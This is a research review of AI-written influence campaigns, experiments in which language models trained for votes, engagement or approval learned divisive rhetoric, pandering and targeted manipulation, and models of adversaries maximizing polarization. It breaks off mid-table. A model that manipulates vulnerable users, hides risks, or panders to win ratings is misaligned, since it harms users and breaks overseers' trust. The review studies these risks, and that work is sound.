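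### Posts for and against tariffs

In June 2025, OpenAI reported in *Operation "Uncle Spam"* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin that were writing about American politics, mainly tariffs. Some of their posts supported tariffs and others attacked them. The posts appeared on X, Bluesky and other platforms.

The operators often produced posts for different sides in a single session, so they were probably not two unconnected groups with opposite views. OpenAI concluded that they probably meant to "exploit existing political divisions" rather than promote a particular position. Their choice of subject supports this reading, because someone who only wanted to help Chinese exporters would have had no reason to write in favor of American tariffs.

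Other evidence is harder to interpret. The operators concentrated on fake personas of American veterans who criticized the administration, and OpenAI mentions no matching set of personas who supported it. They also asked ChatGPT when to post for the most engagement, which would make sense for anyone trying to build an audience in both camps. They wanted code to collect user profiles and follower lists, and help working out people's characteristics and affiliations. They may have planned to use this information to target each camp more precisely, or they may have wanted it for some other purpose.

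The operators, not ChatGPT, appear to have chosen to argue both sides. They asked for the posts, and OpenAI gives no indication that ChatGPT suggested the approach. OpenAI has not published the full prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether the operators ever stated an aim of dividing Americans, as the Internet Research Agency's managers did.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Two. Most of its posts on X got few or no likes or reposts. Some of the accounts had thousands of followers, but the followers rarely responded, and OpenAI could not tell how many of them were real people.

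### One news story with opposite slants

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger operation that used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network had about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

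The operator had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real news reports. Each request specified the format, the length and three or four links to other pages on the site, which let software publish the articles automatically. The operator repeatedly had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. As a hypothetical example, a report about a new refugee shelter could become a story about generosity on one site and about disorder on another. The operator also added political angles to stories that had none.

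According to Anthropic, the network changed sides depending on who was paying. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no sign that a government directed the work. But the network behaved like other firms that sell influence to clients, and no single political agenda would explain why it targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

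The network did take a side on one subject, the Democratic Republic of Congo. It published 318 articles about the country, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and on tensions with Rwanda. On September 11, 2025, its sites posted almost identical articles about the conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. Anthropic thinks one or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict.

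Those 318 articles made up less than 4 percent of the total. Anthropic found that the network wrote articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so much of the other political material may have been filler. A site with a hundred published articles and a consistent slant would have looked like a real local outlet by the time a customer's message appeared on it.

If so, the agency chose to write for both sides but may not have wanted to divide them further. Any division would have been a by-product of its business. Claude wrote with the slant the operator requested. Anthropic rated the network Category Two and says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience.

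### Agents that posted for and against Netanyahu

In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported on campaigns in which AI agents ran the fake accounts. An agent is a language model set up to operate software and work through a task over many steps without a person prompting each one. One of the campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group founded in 2023.

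The *Times* story, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), relies on an unnamed American security official for its account of what IntelEye's agents did. The official said the agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, which replied to posts about Israel's coming national elections and published material both supporting and opposing Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

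The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, quotes IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek as saying that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns." Sellek said the company had used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, for defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to improve detection of such misuse. He said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, he said, with little success.

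Sellek therefore disputes the accounts' purpose but not their existence. Arguing both sides fits his explanation, because a researcher testing a model's abilities might well try it on opposing positions, but it fits a rehearsal for paying clients equally well. In either case, the agents were commenting on real platforms before an election.

Neither article gives the agents' instructions, so it is harder to tell who chose the sides here than in the other cases. IntelEye's staff may have told some agents to support Netanyahu and others to oppose him, or they may have told all of them to join election discussions and attract replies. In the second case, the agents could have ended up on both sides by agreeing with whichever post they were answering, without any strategy to divide people.

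Nobody has published evidence that the agents learned to stir up division as a way to get engagement. That would require showing that their instructions didn't specify which side to take, and that they kept arguing both sides because it brought more engagement.

Surveillance is another reason to create accounts on both sides. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic links the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The operator had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government, in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Anthropic suspects the posts were meant to make fake accounts look trustworthy to the groups the company wanted to watch. An operator with that aim needs believable members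 of both camps but has no obvious reason to make the camps angrier at each other. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the personas on real targets.

### Most operations take one side

Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, only the LKM network wrote for opposing sides.

| Operation | Whom it favored | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
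| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Russia and the local government | Four |
| LKM's fake news sites | Different sides for different audiences | Two |
| Commercial election platform in Malaysia | The sitting prime minister | Two |
| Writers for Russian state media | The Russian government | Not given |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | The Iranian government | Three |
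| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | The Awami League, a party out of power | Three |
| Network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group | The People's Mojahedin | Two |
| Batches of political tweets in Kenya | The Kenyan government | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | The United Arab Emirates | Three |

Other companies' reports show a similar pattern. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) presents nine numbered case studies of influence networks and describes none of them as arguing both sides of the same dispute. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers operations that defended an alleged cult leader in Argentina, praised Russia to African readers and tried to silence critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that criticized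 American data centers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that praised Russia and disparaged Western countries. The think tank is also one of Meta's nine cases, so adding up the reports would count it twice.

These reports cannot establish how common two-sided operations are. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also see only the operators who use their models. An investigator who found only one side of a two-sided operation would record it as one-sided.

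Still, one in nine is a low share, given that an operator with a language model can add posts for the opposing side at almost no cost. If most operators mainly wanted division, more of them would probably argue both sides. Most seem to be promoting a government, party or customer, and good arguments for the other side would work against that.

An operation can also take only one side and still be divisive. The Malaysian platform used census and electoral data to target tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, apparently to help the prime minister. An Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's report ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia. Counting only two-sided operations therefore understates how many operators use division to get what they want.

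### Few operations reached real audiences

Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. The operations with the largest audiences reached them through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material that aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators say the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded. The operation was rated Category Four, although its audience came from the station rather than from anything Claude added.

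OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Russian-linked social media operation in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks a main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Even if a model writes convincingly for both sides, the people running the operation still need accounts on each side that people already follow.

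Companies also apply the Breakout Scale differently. OpenAI's Category Three requires some indication that material reached authentic audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Under OpenAI's definition, that operation would probably be in Category Two.

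The same operation can have a much larger audience on one platform than on another. Meta found that the fake think tank's Facebook pages had only about 200 followers, and its Instagram accounts about 200. OpenAI found Telegram channels in the same operation with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### What changes when agents run the accounts

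Meta reports that every influence network it disrupted and described in its August 2026 report used generative AI. Some used it only for profile pictures, while others built it into automated systems that wrote and published material with little human effort per post. The Israeli influence-for-hire network, for example, used automated accounts to write comments that fitted the conversation and made its main accounts look popular.

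Meta also said it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale. The *New York Times* investigation, published a month later, describes state-backed Iranian and Chinese campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened accounts and posted about politics by themselves. American officials said the campaigns were among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage. This is compatible with Meta's statement, since the *Times* also reported that the campaigns were crude.

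The Iranian campaign's accounts consistently opposed one party, which shows that greater autonomy does not necessarily lead to arguing both sides. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views to nearly 80,000 followers. Meta describes what looks like the same network, with 79,400 Instagram followers, but says only that some of its content was AI-generated, so it is unclear whether agents or people did most of the work.

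Operators in Anthropic's report also automated parts of their work but kept control of the message. The People's Mojahedin network used a shared agent with long-term memory that could keep producing material without a person directing each session. But its instructions came from the group's doctrine, and a committee approved the output. In Bangladesh, a program requested fabricated stories from Claude in fixed batches, always in favor of the same party. The Kenyan operator had chosen the political messages before using Claude.

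This would change if an operator gave agents a target and let them choose the message. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who analyzed the Internet Research Agency's data for the Senate, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, though questions remain about whether they move public opinion. Because opinion is hard to measure, an operator would probably set a target that software can count, such as replies or followers.

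Suppose an agent with a target of this kind runs 20 accounts, all supporting one candidate, and gets 100 replies a day. It then switches half of the accounts to the opposing candidate, and the two groups draw each other's real followers into arguments. If replies rise to 150 a day, the agent has a reason to keep supporting both sides, whoever wins the election. It could discover that this gets more replies within a single campaign by comparing its own results, even if nobody retrained the underlying model. The Malaysian platform already had dashboards that tracked the likes and views its fake accounts generated, although people decided what to do with the numbers.

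Greater autonomy would also make it harder to find out whether a person or an agent chose to sow division. In the Uncle Spam and LKM cases, OpenAI and Anthropic could examine what people had typed into their systems. But operators can run open models such as DeepSeek on their own computers, where no outside company can read the instructions or shut the system down. Investigators may then have only the posts as evidence, as they largely do with IntelEye, and opposing posts look much the same whether a person ordered them or an agent found that they worked.

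## Language models trained to win votes and attention

Whether an AI agent learns to be divisive depends partly on how its audience reacts. Researchers have tested this by training language models to win votes, attention and approval from simulated people. The trained models wrote somewhat more divisive text, and some learned to agree with whatever the user already believed. None of these experiments shows a model driving people apart because greater polarization brought it more reward.

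### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For the election task, a model read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, writing down what each person thought of the messages and which message they preferred.

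El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these reactions. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. Training reduced this quantity:

−log P(preferred message) − λ × [log P(thoughts of member 1) + … + log P(thoughts of member 20)]

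P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and λ is 1 for text feedback and 0 for rejection fine-tuning. With rejection fine-tuning, a message that 11 of the 20 audience members prefer counts as much as one that all 20 prefer, so a message can win even if it alienates nearly half the audience.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new candidates and 1,024 new articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. All figures in the table are percentages.

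| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elections** | | | |
| Qwen: wins against its untrained version | 50 | 52.41 | 53.04 |
| Llama: wins against its untrained version | 50 | 54.16 | 54.87 |
| Qwen: messages with populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Llama: messages with populist rhetoric | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Qwen: messages with disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
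| Llama: messages with disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Social media** | | | |
| Qwen: wins against its untrained version | 50 | 55.44 | 57.51 |
| Llama: wins against its untrained version | 50 | 52.82 | 52.43 |
| Qwen: posts with disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama: posts with disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

These changes are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract reports a 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or about three more posts in every hundred. It also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric, but the two figures come from different models and training methods. The vote gain is from Llama trained with text feedback. The increase in populism is from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which raised Qwen's vote share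 by only 2.4 points.

In one exception left out of the headline figures, Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. Inventing facts was therefore not necessary to win over this audience.

Populist rhetoric is the harm most relevant to polarization. El and Zou treated it as harmful partly because it divides society into "us versus them." In one example, the model's message before training described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution." After training, the message named an enemy and included a promise to oppose "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution."

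When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populism rose again. Llama's rate rose from 20.87 percent to 23.86 percent with rejection fine-tuning and to 24.38 percent with text feedback. Qwen's rate rose by more than a fifth with each method. Election disinformation did not increase on average with this audience.

Populism rose in all eight comparisons of a trained model with its untrained version, and this consistency is more convincing than any single figure. But the untrained Llama model scored 23.02 percent in one set of tests and 20.87 percent in the other, so a difference of two points can apparently arise without training. Llama's increases with the first audience were smaller than that.

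El and Zou also tested whether success with simulated people carries over to real ones, but only for sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to its success rate in simulation. Real voters might react differently because, as El and Zou note, people can use outside knowledge to penalize invented claims.

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the job because it involved election content, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

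### Why the experiment is only partial evidence

El and Zou measured what the models wrote, not whether audience members moved further apart or came to dislike each other. Populist rhetoric might have either effect, but it might also unite most voters against a small elite.

The audience's opinions could not change in this experiment, because each simulated member had a fixed biography and judged each pair of messages separately. Populist messages won because they appealed to opinions that audience members already held. Any division that such messages caused among real voters would therefore be a by-product of winning votes.

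Training also rewarded each message separately, so a model could not learn to anger voters with one message to win more votes with the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to do this with clicks.

The experiment shows that a model can learn divisive rhetoric from a reward unrelated to ideology. The model wrote for whichever candidate it was given, so it was not tied to either side. A company that sold such a model to both parties might make both campaigns more hostile without favoring either.

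### Training and prompting for engagement

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) measured the political slant of news stories that a model had rewritten to be more engaging. GPT-4o-mini wrote a more engaging and a less engaging version of each of 13,508 *New York Times* articles, then rated all the versions from 1 to 10.

| Version | Average engagement | Average polarization |
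|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 |
| More engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 |
| Less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 |

They then trained a Llama model to prefer the more engaging versions and had it rewrite 983 other articles. According to ratings by Google's Gemini, the rewrites raised engagement by 2.57 points and polarization by 1.75. When the researchers gave equal weight to engagement and to keeping polarization down, engagement rose by 2.13 points, about a sixth less, and polarization rose by 0.80, less than half as much.

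The result shows that rewarding engaging text can produce more slanted text, but the two qualities were already linked in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini's more engaging articles scored 2.8 points higher on polarization than its less engaging ones, so the Llama model may have copied the way GPT-4o-mini writes engaging articles. Human raters also found the more engaging original articles more polarizing, which suggests that the link isn't specific to one model.

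Most of the articles leaned left or were neutral, so a higher polarization score mostly meant a stronger slant to the left, which might persuade readers without widening the gap between groups.

Language models may also favor polarizing posts even when nobody asks them for engaging posts. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the text of 100 social media posts, without likes or authors' names, and asked them to choose ten. The researchers varied the instructions and rated how polarizing each post was from 0 to 1.

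| Instruction | Average polarization of chosen posts compared with all posts |
|---|---|
| Choose posts likely to provoke debate | +0.231 |
| Rank the posts, with no stated goal | +0.208 |
| Choose posts likely to get likes, shares and comments | +0.157 |
| Choose informative posts | +0.149 |

The models showed a weaker preference for polarizing posts when asked for engagement than when given no goal, so the engagement goal cannot fully explain the preference. Subject matter may explain part of it, since the models chose more posts about news and social issues and fewer about daily life, especially when they had no stated goal. Asking for engagement had a clearer effect on toxicity. The models tended to accept or prefer toxic posts when selecting for engagement and to avoid them when selecting for information.

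On posts from X, the models also chose left-leaning authors more often than those authors' share of the pool would predict, although right-leaning authors were more numerous.

### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether a model learns to treat people differently when doing so earns better ratings. They trained models on the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down from simulated users. After each round, they retrained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then let it talk to users again.

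In therapy-style conversations, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change, presumably because the test questions did not resemble conversations with those users.

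Another set of conversations dealt with politics. The model inferred each user's opinion from how they asked a question and learned to agree strongly with that opinion, however extreme. It had often agreed with users before training, and training made this worse. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, but the trained model still learned to give harmful political answers from the borderline conversations that remained.

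Such a model would give left-wing and right-wing users opposite answers for the same reward. But each conversation was a single exchange, so making a user more extreme could not increase the model's reward. The model was rewarded for matching users' opinions, and the researchers did not test whether those opinions changed.

A third set of conversations did reward the model for changing users' behavior. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later answers more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It had learned to change users' behavior as a means to better ratings later.

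Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. They also did not test a political version, in which users with hardened opinions would give better ratings. But their experiment shows that a language model can learn to influence a user to earn a later reward, even when that reward is only one step away.

### Chatbots that moderate opinions or correct false beliefs

Conversations with chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

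The basic finding looks sound, although the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers say their corrected analysis gives results of similar size. Brendan Nyhan, who was not involved in the study, said he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

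Chatbots may not lead people to the truth by default. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. They ran the experiment first with a version that had almost no safeguards, then with the standard version, and then with an instruction to use only accurate arguments.

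| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The scale runs from 0 to 100. The direction of the change depended on the researchers' instructions, and OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference. The instruction to be accurate mattered much more when the chatbot was promoting a conspiracy theory. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one.

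*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports a 2026 experiment in which Americans talked with chatbots, some of which defied what people expect of a party's supporters. Talking with the chatbots that defied expectations made participants less hostile to their political opponents and made the parties' positions seem closer together. Participants' own views on the issues barely changed.

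The design of a conversation also affects how much it reduces polarization. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 527 Americans took part in structured political arguments. Immediately afterward, polarization fell more among people whose dialogue fitted their existing attitudes than among people whose dialogue went against those attitudes. Overall, the AI versions did not consistently improve attitudes toward the other side more than the versions without AI.

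In both experiments, researchers designed the conversations, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbot use. In a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested widely used chatbots using tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society. He concluded that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. A critic writing for UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science.

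Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI Pandering*. They had language models pose as users with different political views and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbot moved toward the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

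### Chatbots that harden opinions

Steve Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* provides the most direct evidence that agreeable chatbots affect people's politics. In three experiments with 3,285 Americans, short conversations with sycophantic (overly agreeable and validating) chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect.

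*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments with sycophantic chatbots. The first concerned gun control, while participants in the control group talked about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and health care. The third separated the effects of presenting facts that support the user's side from the effects of telling users they are right. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme, and validation mainly for people's enjoyment.

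Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the effect is similar on the left and the right, a chatbot that flatters everyone would push the two sides apart. However, the conversations were brief and do not show how long the effect lasts.

An ordinary chatbot may have this kind of effect without special instructions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a rule behind sets of numbers. People who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their guesses, much like people whose chatbot was instructed to provide confirming examples. The task was not political, so the experiment shows only how selective evidence can increase confidence.

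Language models may also have changed how people write about politics. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Afterward, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative, but toxicity and hostility fell. The ideological change was about enough to move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30 percent of their side.

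The change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of AI assistance. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This echoing reinforced opinions when both people were on the same side and, to a lesser extent, softened disagreements when they were not.

Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as comment length and how predictable the wording was. They measured ideology by comparing users' phrases with those used in congressional speeches. AI assistance might make comments sound more like these speeches even if the users' opinions stayed the same. The study is therefore better evidence that people's posts changed than that their beliefs did.

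### How the reward could explain the difference

In most of the experiments on human participants, researchers instructed a chatbot to agree, disagree or argue for a position. These experiments show how each behavior affects people, but not which of them training would produce. The result of training depends on who provides the reward and how much information the model has about them.

Users probably give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them. Rathje's participants chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that disputed it, and rated its arguments as better. Training a model on such ratings would do little to reward it for correcting users.

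Commercial models also learn from paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions. Williams and colleagues point out that the model generally has no information about the rater, so it cannot tailor its answer to them. To see why this matters, suppose half the raters hold an opinion of −0.6 and half 0.6, and each rater's approval score is 1 minus the squared distance between their opinion and the answer.

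| Answer | Approval from raters at −0.6 | Approval from raters at 0.6 | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Always 0.6 | −0.44 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Matches each rater | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model trained for approval does best with moderate answers when it cannot identify the rater, because approval falls faster as an answer gets further from the rater's opinion. If it can identify the rater, it does best by telling people on each side what they want to hear. Chatbots that remember their users might therefore pander more.

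A chatbot widens the gap between the two groups only if it pushes people beyond their current opinions, as the one-sided facts in Rathje's experiment did. Suppose each conversation moves users a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. Answers that match users' opinions would leave the distance between the groups at 1.2, while moderate answers would reduce it to 1.08.

That experiment also suggests that a chatbot could earn approval without making anyone more extreme, because people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. A company could reward a friendly tone and accurate facts separately. This may be difficult, because *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that warmer models can become more likely to repeat a user's mistakes.

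This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies changed only the reward and then measured real users' politics. Mainstream chatbots might also give moderate answers because companies instruct them to be balanced, or because of the text they learned from.

Rewarding chatbots for long conversations could encourage them to endorse users' delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people with strong delusions may have talked longer and so received more endorsements.

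Training would reward a chatbot for hardening users' opinions only if those users then came back more often, stayed longer or gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues trained models on rewards up to ten steps ahead and saw no clear increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so better methods for learning over long conversations could give a different result.

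## Mathematical models of an agent that gains from division

Researchers have used mathematical models to study when division would be an agent's best plan, which the experiments on language models did not test. The mathematical models assume that the agent can shape opinions and knows how people influence one another. Whether it gains from division then depends on what it wants. An agent that wants to move average opinion should push everyone the same way. A ruler who needs majority support and may have to reverse policy can gain from an evenly split public, but a ruler who expects to hand power to a rival may prefer a united one.

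### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published an opinion-dynamics model, a set of equations for how people's opinions change as they hear their contacts. Each person i has an inner opinion sᵢ, which never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which does. Everyone starts by expressing their inner opinion. They then repeatedly replace what they express with a weighted average of their own inner opinion and what their contacts are expressing:

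new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between persons i and j. The expressed opinions eventually settle at

z = (I + L)⁻¹s

I is the identity matrix, and L is the network's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry of L is the total strength of one person's ties. Every other entry is minus the strength of the tie between two people, or zero if they have none.

Researchers who use the model usually measure division in two ways. Polarization is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the mean opinion z̄, which equals the variance multiplied by the number of people. Disagreement counts only differences between contacts:

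polarization = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

disagreement = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)², with each pair of contacts counted once

If two people have a tie of strength 1 and inner opinions of 1 and −1, the first person starts by expressing 1, then moves to 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and settles at 1/3. The second person's expressed opinions are the same with the sign reversed. Each person ends up expressing two-thirds of their own inner opinion plus one-third of the other person's.

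| Inner opinions | Expressed opinions | Mean | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| 1 and −1 | 1/3 and −1/3 | 0 | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Suppose an agent can set both people's inner opinions anywhere between −1 and 1. To maximize the mean, it should set both to 1, which leaves no polarization. To maximize polarization, it should set one to −1 and the other to 1, and it doesn't matter which person gets which.

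Pushing two neutral people apart produces four times as much polarization as pushing only one of them. An operator who wanted division would therefore have a reason to work on both sides, as the Internet Research Agency did.

### Adversaries who maximize division

In 2020, two groups of researchers independently used this model to study an adversary whose only goal is division. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, let the adversary take over a limited number of accounts, k, and set their inner opinions anywhere from 0 to 1. Everyone else's inner opinion stays the same, but the opinions they express change as they hear from the hijacked accounts.

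Chen and Rácz proved that the adversary should always set a hijacked account's opinion to one of the extremes, 0 or 1, because polarization and disagreement grow faster the further an opinion moves from the others. They also proved that hijacking k accounts can raise polarization by at most 3k and disagreement by at most 8dk, where d is the largest total tie strength that any one person has.

Choosing the best accounts is harder. With 548 users and 20 accounts to hijack, there are about 10⁴² ways to choose the accounts and set each to one extreme or the other. That is too many to check, so Chen and Rácz tested shortcuts. A "greedy" adversary takes over one account at a time, always picking the one that adds most to division. This worked best, but it requires knowing everyone's opinions and contacts. Taking over the accounts with opinions closest to the average often did nearly as well, and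 an adversary could roughly identify those accounts without knowing their contacts.

They tried the greedy method on two real networks, one of Twitter users discussing the 2013 Delhi elections and one of people who posted in a politics forum on Reddit.

| | Polarization before | Polarization after 20 takeovers | Disagreement before | Disagreement after 20 takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 548 users | 0.29 | 2.34 | 0.48 | 2.12 |
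| Reddit, 556 users | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.14 |

In a network of 548 Twitter users, polarization rose eightfold after the adversary took over fewer than 4 percent of the accounts. A typical user's distance from the average opinion rose from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of that increase came from the hijacked accounts themselves. If half the users had expressed 0 and the other half 1, the distance would have been 0.5. Chen and Rácz conclude that simple methods can significantly disrupt a network. That is true in relative terms, but these users still mostly agreed after the attack.

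The adversary also has to push each account in the right direction. In an artificial network with two communities that already leaned opposite ways, hijacking random accounts and setting their opinions to random extremes reduced polarization, probably because many of the accounts then contradicted their own community.

Chen and Rácz suspected that no fast method could always find the best accounts. In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works on every network. They also showed that if the network isn't very divided to begin with, an adversary who knows only who is connected to whom can still do a guaranteed fraction of the damage they could do if they also knew everyone's opinions.

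### Where an adversary should split a network

*Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) models an adversary that can influence everyone but has a limited budget. Everyone starts with an opinion of 0, and the squares of the new inner opinions can add up to at most R². The paper proves that disagreement cannot exceed R²/4 on any network. Disagreement is greatest at intermediate tie strengths, because people without a tie have no contact to disagree with and people with a strong tie average away their differences.

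They also worked out the largest possible sum of polarization and disagreement, which is R²/(1 + λ₂). Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and it is small when a network nearly falls into two separate parts. The adversary reaches this maximum roughly by pushing those two parts in opposite directions. For a given total strength of ties, the hardest network to divide is one where everyone has an equal tie to everyone else.

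A made-up network of four people shows the difference this makes. Ana and Ben are close friends, joined by a tie of strength 1, and so are Carl and Dana. Each of the four ties between the two pairs has a strength of 0.1. The adversary can push each person to 1 or −1, so all three plans below take the same effort.

| Plan | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement in one round | Disagreement over endless rounds |
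|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push everyone the same way | all 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
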